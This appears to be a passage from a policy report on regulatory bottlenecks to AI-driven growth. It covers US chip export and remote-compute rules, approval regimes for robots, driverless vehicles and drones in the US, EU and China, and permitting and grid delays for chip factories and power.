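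Yet none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, the date of the latest figures. Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, and in August it had put its revenue from Chinese data centres at close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The records don't show why the approved chips hadn't shipped. Strict conditions may have put buyers off, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to discourage them. In 2025 it urged companies to avoid the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington then allowed them to buy. The number of approved chips is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power reached China.

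### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip may be able to rent one in another country. As American export controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips were probably smuggled onward, but renting seemed legal, since the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules.

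The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 closes much of this route. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to customers from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, plus Macau. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

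A Chinese company could still do useful research below that limit, but it couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Renting from several data centres wouldn't get around the limit if the centres shared the work, because the rule counts linked data centres together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

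Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking who the customers are, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A data centre's refusal to provide information is also a warning sign that the supplier must resolve. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators whose installed chips were already over the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and the rule also covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

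Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The main exception is for companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. An American developer can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for this licence, but a Malaysian competitor must get one first.

The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over rented computing, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the new rule appears to expand the agency's authority without that bill. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited large rentals to Chinese companies. That position could expose data centres to penalties for past rentals.

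The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that the government never enforced. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the plan would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped exports to many countries. It would also have required a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models. The repeal removed that general control on weights, but the government issued a separate export order against one AI model in 2026.

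### The Entity List and the defence bill

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six related firms to the Entity List. They now need a licence to receive anything covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse it, according to The Star's *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* (2026). *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that one of the firms is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the decision "erroneous" and denied any diversion of chips. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

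The listing came more than two years after American authorities began investigating Megaspeed. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list a month later. A blacklist doesn't restrict a company until officials add its name, and a company can buy many chips in two years. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also noted that the listing lacked the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that all advanced AI chips were covered anyway.

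The case became a political scandal because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Members of both parties then tried to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lau and colleagues list four bills that could supply the text, including these three:

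- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China. The revised version would also put the most advanced chips off limits to Chinese companies for good, whether they wanted to buy them or use them remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and report suspected diversion.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China.

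None of these provisions had become law by early December. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions. But the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to put American buyers first, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Huang met President Trump.

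### Dutch and Chinese licences

The United States can't control the chip industry alone. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but after American pressure it did not renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the machine. Since September 2023 the government has also required export licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. It extended the requirement to two more models in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

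Licensing chipmaking tools takes longer to have an effect than licensing chips, because a factory can keep using the machines it already has, while a data centre that can't get new chips falls behind within months. Those machines still need spare parts and repairs, so the MATCH Act covers servicing as well as sales.

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, including those in robot motors and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. The Commerce Ministry has 45 working days to decide on an application. Within weeks of the new requirement, magnet shortages had stopped production at some foreign car plants.

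A second set of Chinese rules, announced in October 2025, went much further. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. Officials would have judged licence applications for advanced chip uses case by case. After talks with Washington, China suspended these rules until 10 November 2026, but kept the licence requirements from April 2025. Unless Beijing has extended the suspension, companies that make chips and chipmaking machines outside China may need Chinese permission for some exports after that date.

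### How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Export licences mainly change where chips go. When demand exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to a buyer elsewhere. The licences don't limit how many chips a developer in the United States can install, and may leave more for it to buy. They could therefore slow self-reinforcing progress in China while doing little to slow it in the United States, where the leading developers are.

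There is good evidence that the controls have made computing power scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. Still, his figure is less than a quarter of the number of chips BIS had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026.

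The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. That would be a little over two turns of the software loop. But the controls can't explain the whole gap, because American developers also started earlier and had more money.

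Critics of chip controls often cite DeepSeek's V3 model, which came close to the best American models in December 2024, but V3 is better evidence that the first controls were too weak than that controls can't work. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, a small amount of computing for a model of that quality. Scarcity may have pushed the company to find more efficient methods. But Nvidia had designed the H800, with slower connections between chips, to comply with the 2022 rules, and the US government didn't tighten the rules to cover it until October 2023.

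Smuggling and rental make the effect of the controls harder to judge. Huang admitted under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, and Reuters found that a Chinese university on the Entity List had bought H200s in October. Supporters of more trade with China see such cases as proof that chips get past the controls. The same cases also suggest that a narrow gap between Chinese and American models may partly reflect weak enforcement, in which case the November rule could widen it.

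The longer-term dispute is over whether keeping Nvidia out of China helps Huawei. Huang argues that it gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can earn money and improve its chips. The Business Times calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. Beijing's advice against buying Nvidia's H20 weakens the argument, because it suggests that China would protect Huawei anyway. Huawei's manufacturers also still have no EUV machines. They can make advanced chips by exposing each layer several times with older equipment, but this costs more and produces more faulty chips. If China learns to build its own EUV machines, the tool licences will do much less to limit its chipmaking.

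## What the law requires of robots, vehicles, drones and factory machines

An American company can put a robot to work in its own factory without regulatory approval. If the same robot assists in surgery, its maker needs FDA clearance, and a driverless taxi in California needs state permits before it can carry paying passengers. Where a machine works usually matters more than its design, because most approval rules protect people who can't be trained to keep clear of it, such as patients and pedestrians. In the European Union, however, some robots that rely on machine learning for safety will need an outside certificate from January 2027, even in factories.

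### Inside an American factory

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, has no specific standards for robots, according to its *Robotics* page. Employers have a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. They must also follow general machinery rules, such as guarding moving parts and locking off the power before repairs. A company that installs a welding robot, for example, usually puts it behind a fence with a door that stops the robot when it opens. The wiring may need an ordinary local permit, but the company does not have to wait for approval of the robot itself.

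OSHA enforces these duties afterwards, often following an accident or a complaint. According to the trade magazine Control Design, the agency can cite an employer only if a rule or the general duty applies, the employer violated it, and an employee was exposed to a hazard. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was about $16,500, less than the price of many industrial robots.

Most companies also follow ISO 10218, a voluntary international standard. Its first part sets out how manufacturers should design a safe robot, and its second covers the finished installation, including fences, tools and conveyor belts. The 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. The changes listed by ANSI, the American standards institute, include two classes of robot with different requirements for safety functions, a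 test of the maximum force that a class I robot can exert, and cybersecurity requirements. The new edition also has rules for robots that share a space with people.

The standard has some legal weight even though nobody has to certify that a factory meets it. OSHA (1987) issued a staff instruction allowing inspectors to use an early American robot standard, the forerunner of today's national version of ISO 10218. The agency's technical manual now also has a chapter on robots. The law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* explains that the chapter is not a rule, but OSHA may use it to support a citation. A company that ignores the standard takes a legal risk, but it can still switch the robot on as soon as its own engineers are ready.

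### Robots that can fall over

Walking humanoids don't fit these standards well. An ordinary robot arm is safest with its power off, because brakes hold it still, but a humanoid without power falls over, perhaps onto someone. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, found that most robot standards are written for stable machines and don't account for how humanoids move. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British manufacturing association MTA, balancing robots were already in use although no ISO safety standard covered them.

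The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is now writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which it lists as a committee draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, says Novanta, a robot parts supplier that is helping to draft it, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that keep the public out, so it won't help a company that wants to put humanoids in shops or homes. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular applications, will follow.

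A car factory in the United States can use humanoids today without waiting for permission, even if a standard for them takes three years. Until then, its managers will find it harder to show an inspector, an insurer or a court that they took reasonable care, so they may keep people out of the robots' area. The lack of a standard therefore limits how companies can use humanoids among workers, but hardly affects areas where only robots work.

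### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a directive from 2006. It covers machines that a company builds for its own use as well as those it sells. Most makers will still self-certify. The regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of higher-risk machinery, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Some cover familiar hazards, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The new categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

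A warehouse robot has to stop before it hits someone. If it uses a laser scanner and a fixed rule, such as stopping when anything comes within a metre, the maker can self-certify. If it relies on a camera program that learned to recognise people from pictures, the maker may need a certificate from a notified body, as most makers of medical software do. The assessment covers only the safety function, so a robot that uses machine learning to plan its route or grip a box can avoid it by using a conventional scanner to protect people.

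The European Union's regulation forbids notified bodies, the organizations that assess machines, to certify one that fails the safety requirements, so they can block it. Nobody can measure the wait for a certificate yet, because the requirement doesn't apply yet. A shortage of assessors could also be a problem. A new assessor can begin work only after a country nominates it and the European Commission and the other member states have had time to object. They have two weeks if the assessor is accredited and two months if it isn't.

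Companies also disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers only programs that go on learning after sale. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it also covers programs that learned during development and never change afterwards, because their behaviour is just as hard to predict. Most safety functions built with machine learning would then need a certificate. Under the narrower definition, a maker could avoid the assessment by freezing the program before sale, which many would do anyway.

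The 2026 changes to the AI Act keep the outside assessment but simplify the rules around it. The AI Act would have applied its own high-risk requirements to AI safety components in machines, on top of the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says in its analysis *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers will in principle need only one conformity assessment instead of two, but that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

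The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that makes a robot pack boxes faster should therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but one that detects whether a person is in the way would not.

### China's standards for humanoids

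China doesn't appear to require a special permit to install a humanoid robot in a factory. In late 2025 its industry ministry set up a committee to write standards for humanoids and other AI-controlled robots, and early in 2026 the committee published a framework for them. The framework is a plan for common parts, tests and safety requirements, and doesn't require manufacturers to wait for approval. Robot makers can also apply for a voluntary national quality certificate.

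Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. American factories installed far fewer, though they don't need approval either. Subsidies, local suppliers and the size of China's manufacturing industry explain the difference better than light regulation does.

### Driverless vehicles

American carmakers self-certify their cars against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars later and order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well a computer drives. The robotaxi company Waymo needed no special federal approval to build its current fleet because its cars still have steering wheels and pedals.

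Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did need federal permission because its vehicle has neither. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) granted it an exemption covering eight federal standards until 31 July 2028. Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. Some application papers in the public file date from 28 January, so the process took at least six months. An earlier applicant, the delivery company Nuro, waited about 16 months, from October 2018 to February 2020, for an exemption for a small driverless van.

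This kind of exemption allows a company at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox plans to eventually make 10,000 a year at its California factory, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi*. Unless the rules change, it could put only a quarter of that output on American roads. The cap limits growth more than a slow approval would, because the company can't avoid it by applying earlier.

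The rules may well change. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated vehicles, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A separate proposal would drop manual controls for lights and turn signals, and the public could comment on it until 26 November 2026, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once all the changes are complete. The agency is also working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, but it intends to let developers certify their own compliance, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

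Some companies may not wait for the new rules. NHTSA acknowledged in its Zoox decision that it has limited authority over autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) suggests that this should make Tesla more confident that it doesn't need an exemption.

State and city governments decide whether a driverless service may operate, and their rules vary widely. Hawaii, California, Nevada, Arizona, Texas and Arkansas require permits or state authorisation, according to KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations* (2026). In New Mexico, a company can test a driverless truck after giving the state five days' notice. The process took much longer in California, where Waymo applied to the state's utilities regulator in December 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco and received it eight months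 later.

Washington, D.C., has no process for approving driverless taxis. Its law allows tests only with a human safety driver, and Waymo has tested there for more than two years. A bill would have let driverless taxis operate by 2028, capped at 200 per company and 800 in total, but a council committee rejected it in late 2026, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Opponents worried about jobs and how the cars would handle protests and motorcades. Waymo already operates in 15 other cities, so the refusal keeps it out of one market and does little to slow the technology.

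In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of car before sale, and the approval is valid in every member state. The operator of a fully driverless service generally also needs national or local permission. Approval of automated cars has been slow partly because regulators first had to write the technical rules. In December 2021, Mercedes received the first German approval for a system that drives the car in slow motorway traffic, almost a year after the international rule for such systems took effect.

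China also requires approval before sale. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two car models that can drive themselves in limited conditions, two years after it announced a pilot scheme for such cars. Robotaxi companies need separate permits from the cities where they operate.

### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Under American rules for small drones, the pilot must normally be able to see the aircraft. To fly it out of sight, the operator needs a waiver from the FAA, which aims to decide within 90 days. Companies that deliver goods for payment usually need further approvals. Matternet got the first FAA design certificate for a delivery drone in September 2022, after about four years of evaluation.

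In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule to replace most of these case-by-case decisions. Operators would need a permit or a certificate, depending on the size and risk of the operation, and manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted industry standards. Companies still need individual approvals until a final rule takes effect.

In the EU, operators need authorisation from the national aviation authority for most drone flights beyond their sight. For some short flights over an area closed to the public, they can file a declaration instead. China requires airworthiness certificates for larger drones. The Chinese company EHang received a design certificate for its pilotless passenger aircraft in October 2023, about 1,000 days after the authorities accepted its application.

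The FAA's flight rules don't apply indoors. A company can use a drone to count stock inside a warehouse without FAA approval, but may need a waiver to fly the same drone to another warehouse across town.

### One humanoid in four places

The table shows which approvals a humanoid robot would need in four places if it used a camera and a learned program to avoid people. In all four, the robot's Wi-Fi needs the usual radio checks. American employers also have the general duty to keep workers safe.

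| Place | United States | European Union, from 20 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | No approval | Outside certificate if the learned safety program counts as self-evolving; self-certification for the rest |
| Warehouse | No approval | Same as in the chip factory |
| Hospital | No approval to carry linen; FDA clearance to assist in surgery | Same as in the chip factory to carry linen; medical-device certificate to assist in surgery |
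| Street | No federal approval; state or city permission in some places | Same as in the chip factory, plus any permission under national or local road rules |

Chipmakers usually want suppliers to show that their equipment follows SEMI S2, the chip industry's safety guideline. This can take time, but the chipmaker can waive the requirement at any time. Whether a hospital robot needs regulatory approval depends on its purpose. FDA clearance takes about five months on average, including the time the maker spends answering questions. European certificates for medical devices often take more than a year.

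The rules for streets are the least predictable. Federal car standards don't apply to a humanoid walking along the pavement, and many state laws on delivery robots assume a small machine on wheels. In 2017 San Francisco required permits for delivery robots on its pavements and allowed no more than nine in the city. A company would have needed one of those permits even if its robot had worked safely in warehouses for years.

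### Limits on foreign robots

A robot that needs no approval for use at work may still face import restrictions. In December 2025 the FCC stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones, with some exceptions, on national security grounds. Companies can't import or sell a new model in the United States without that authorisation, but the decision lets them keep selling existing models. The Commerce Department has also banned Chinese and Russian automated-driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year, and hardware from those countries that connects cars to the internet starting with the 2030 model year.

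The main American measure on factory robots has been an investigation that the Commerce Department opened in September 2025 into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. It can lead to tariffs, which would make a Chinese robot arm more expensive but wouldn't make the buyer wait for a licence. China's export licences for rare-earth magnets could slow American robot makers more, because a robot's motors need magnets wherever the company assembles it.

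European rules can also restrict trade unintentionally. Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product assessments, but the EU has refused to update the agreement since 2021. The part covering machinery will be out of date when the new regulation takes effect in January. About 25% of companies in the Swiss machinery industry have no branch or dealer in the EU and could lose sales there, according to cash.ch's *EU erwägt Übergangsregelung für Schweizer Maschinenexporte*. The Commission is considering temporary rules to prevent this.

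### Robots that build robots

Most of the work in an industrial explosion would take place where American law requires no approval. A company could use robots in a private factory to cut metal, wind motors and assemble new robots. It could put the new robots to work on the same production line that day and change their software every night. Workplace rules would matter less as robots replaced the staff, because OSHA can't cite an employer unless an employee is exposed to a hazard. A company that needed people only for occasional repairs would have to protect them during those visits, but could otherwise run its machines as it liked.

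The company would need permission when its robots left the site. For example, a driverless truck carrying motors between two factories in Texas would need state authorisation, but the company could hire human drivers until it got that. It would also need approval to sell robots for surgery or run driverless taxis, but it could expand production without doing either.

The EU would have more control, because its Machinery Regulation also covers robots that a company builds for itself. If each generation of robots had a new learned safety program, each might need a new certificate. However, the certificate covers a design, so the company could then make a million copies without further approval.

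The company could also avoid most of the assessments by keeping people away from the robots with a fence and a conventional safety switch, because the robots then wouldn't need a learned program to detect people. It could self-certify the fence and the switch, and keep improving everything else. This would be harder for humanoids that work among people. A humanoid has to keep its balance to avoid falling on someone, so a notified body might treat a learned balance program as a safety function.

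A limit on how many can be made would be much harder to get around. Forethought roughly estimates that robot factories could double their numbers in about a year, but a fixed limit like the one on exempt vehicles would hold output at 2,500 a year. No such limit applies to factory robots in the United States, the EU or China. A company that wanted to double its robots every year would more often have to wait for permission to build the next factory and connect it to the power grid.

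## How long chip factories and power supply wait for permits

A large chip factory in the United States often waits a year or more for permits and then takes about three years to build and equip. Power supply can take even longer, though waiting for a gas turbine or a new power line often causes more of the delay than waiting for a permit. These waits directly slow the chip production loop, and they also slow the software loop if AI research needs ever more computing.

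How much a faster permit helps depends on whether the wait for it overlaps with other waits. Suppose a gas plant needs an air permit that takes one year and a turbine that takes four years to arrive. If the developer orders the turbine on the day it applies for the permit, a faster permit won't open the plant any sooner. If the bank won't pay for the turbine until the developer has the permit, the two waits total five years, and a faster permit would shorten that.

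### Permits for a chip factory

The first step may be an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires one when a federal agency makes a major decision about a project, such as giving it money or a permit. A privately funded factory on private land may therefore not need one. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered chipmakers large federal subsidies, and CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned that this money could trigger NEPA reviews. The most thorough kind of review took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to White House figures cited in VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That average covers 1,276 reviews of many kinds of projects, including roads and pipelines. In October 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised chip factories from NEPA review, including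 those that began construction by the end of that year.

Chip factories release solvents, acids and powerful greenhouse gases, so a large one also needs an air permit before construction starts on anything that will emit them. A state or county agency usually issues the permit under rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Clean Air Act, the permitting agency has a year to decide once an application is complete. According to a 2017 White House report that VerWey cites, the process can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects, and air permits were the main barrier to approving such factories on time.

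A company that wants to fill in wetlands also needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the state normally has up to a year to certify that the work meets water-quality rules. The EPA (2026) announced a final rule on 2 December that is meant to return these certifications to their original purpose of protecting water quality. Water reviews can happen at the same time as other reviews. When Samsung applied in 2014 to expand its factory in Austin, Texas, the Corps, the state environmental agency and the city reviewed the project simultaneously.

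New chemicals go through a separate EPA review. A supplier that invents a chemical for etching chips must notify the agency at least 90 days before making or importing it, and then wait for a decision. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA typically finished fewer than one in ten of these reviews within 90 days. But a chipmaker can build its factory while the supplier waits, and start production with chemicals already on the market.

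The chipmaker therefore needs zoning approval, any wetlands permit, any required environmental review and its air permit before main construction begins. It can usually apply for its long-term operating permit for air pollution after the factory opens.

### Building times by country

VerWey compared 635 new chip factories built around the world between 1990 and 2020. The time from the start of construction to the start of production averaged 682 days, but it varied by region:

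| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Chip factories in the United States took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s. Over the same period, the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22 in the United States and rose from 14 to 95 in China.

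VerWey argues that permitting is part of the reason American chip factories take longer to build. His data don't measure how large a part, because they count time only from the start of construction, after the company has the permits it needs to begin. A chipmaker that waits three years for an environmental review and then builds in 600 days would look faster than average. The slower American building times must come mostly from something other than these initial permits, such as labour, working hours, factory design or permits needed during construction. The data also leave out expansions of existing factories, which leading chipmakers often prefer.

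Later industry figures include the earlier steps. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, estimates that a factory takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte blames both slow American permits and the fact that builders there don't work around the clock. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* cites a shortage of construction workers and of builders experienced in such projects, since the United States had gone more than 20 years without building chip factories on a large scale.

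### TSMC in Arizona and Micron in New York

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began construction about a year later. The CHIPS Act did not exist yet, so the company didn't have to wait for a subsidy review. It started volume production at the end of 2024, roughly three and a half years after construction began and a year later than planned. TSMC blamed the delay on a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, also complained in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Permits delayed the start of construction by a year at most, though they may have slowed the work after that.

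Micron announced a huge memory-chip factory near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and hoped to start building in 2024. The site had wetlands and habitat for endangered bats, and New York requires its own environmental review. The final environmental report came out in November 2025, and Micron broke ground in January 2026, more than three years after the announcement. It expects to start production around 2030, so construction should still take longer than the wait before it.

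Reviews may not explain all of Micron's delay in New York, because memory prices collapsed in 2023 and the company cut its spending on new factories. But Micron faced the same weak market in Idaho, where it broke ground on another memory factory next to its headquarters in September 2022 and expects the first chips in mid-2027. New York's slower start was therefore probably due in large part to the site and its reviews.

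Before work began in New York, Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that delays to chip projects were costing $5 million a day. Another project was Amkor's $2 billion plant for packaging finished chips near Peoria, Arizona. Residents objected to the location, and Amkor later moved the project to another site in the city.

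Sometimes a company runs short of money after it gets its permits. Intel began work on a factory in Ohio in 2022 and planned to open it in 2025. When TrendForce, a market research firm, compared American projects, the opening had slipped to the end of 2026. Intel has since postponed it to 2030 or 2031 to save money and match demand, so a faster permit would have made no difference.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

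A chip factory needs specialized equipment as well as a building. ASML's most advanced lithography machines commonly take 12 to 18 months from order to delivery, and each one ships in 40 freight containers. Chipmakers can order them during construction, so the two waits usually overlap. The wait for machines could become the longest one if many companies built factories at once, because ASML and its suppliers would have to expand production.

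Memory is already in short supply. In October 2025 the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix said it had sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Two months later Micron said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what some important customers wanted. A data centre with permits and power can therefore still lack the memory for its AI processors. New factories would ease the shortage, so some of today's permit delays for memory plants may cause AI chip shortages several years later.

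### Changing a factory after it opens

The chip technology loop depends on improving existing factories as well as building new ones. Installing a new etching machine may change a factory's emissions, so the chipmaker may need a new air permit first. An AI system that found a better process every week would be of little use if each change took months to approve.

Regulators can avoid these delays by issuing flexible air permits. Under one such permit, Intel made 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes at its factory in Aloha, Oregon, without separate approvals, as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed limit. According to VerWey, this saved the company hundreds of business days. Intel said that without the permit it would probably have moved production to places where it could make changes more easily, such as Ireland or Israel. A limit on total emissions suits rapid technical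 change because the company waits for approval once and can then make as many improvements as the limit allows.

### The federal permitting law of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* calls it the biggest overhaul of the permitting process in decades. The act sets deadlines of one or two years for NEPA reviews, according to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Senate bill. Congress had already set similar limits in 2023, so the changes to what happens after a review may matter more. In most cases an agency will have 120 days to decide, and opponents will have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits, according to CONTRACTOR's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. Opponents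 previously had up to six years to bring many of these lawsuits.

The law will help a chip factory only if the project needs a federal permit or takes federal money. It may do little for the air permit, which has been the main obstacle for chipmakers. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) lists parts on environmental review, water, endangered species, electricity transmission, energy permits and historic sites, but none on the Clean Air Act.

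BAAJA also limits agencies' power to revoke or change permits already in effect, except in cases such as fraud, breaches of the law or immediate danger. A future administration would therefore find it harder to slow AI by withdrawing federal permits from power projects.

### Connecting to the grid

A company that wants to connect a large data centre to the grid applies to a utility. Engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the extra load, and the utility then builds any new lines and substations needed. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said that large data centres there might have to wait up to seven years. Ember, an energy research organisation, put the average wait at seven to ten years in Europe's main data-centre hubs, such as Frankfurt and Dublin.

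Power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American project that opened in 2023 took almost five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. This includes the time to build the plant and any delay by its owner. Most projects drop out, and about 14% of the capacity that joined the queue between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023.

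Regulators approve the rules for these queues, but much of the work would be necessary even without regulation, because an overloaded line can fail. Equipment is also scarce. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. After approving a connection, a utility could still need two and a half years to get the transformer, unless it had ordered one in advance.

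Permits matter most for long-distance power lines. The developers of SunZia, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years on planning and approvals before starting construction in 2023, which they expected to take about three years. BAAJA gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) more power to approve lines between states when a state doesn't act. This could make a large difference to such projects, but it came too late for any line that a data centre will use in the next few years.

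No single federal rule yet determines how quickly large users must get a grid connection. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for users that draw more than 20 megawatts, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*. FERC's response in June 2026 did not go as far as the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). FERC told each regional grid operator under its authority to show that its rules for large users were adequate or propose better ones. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

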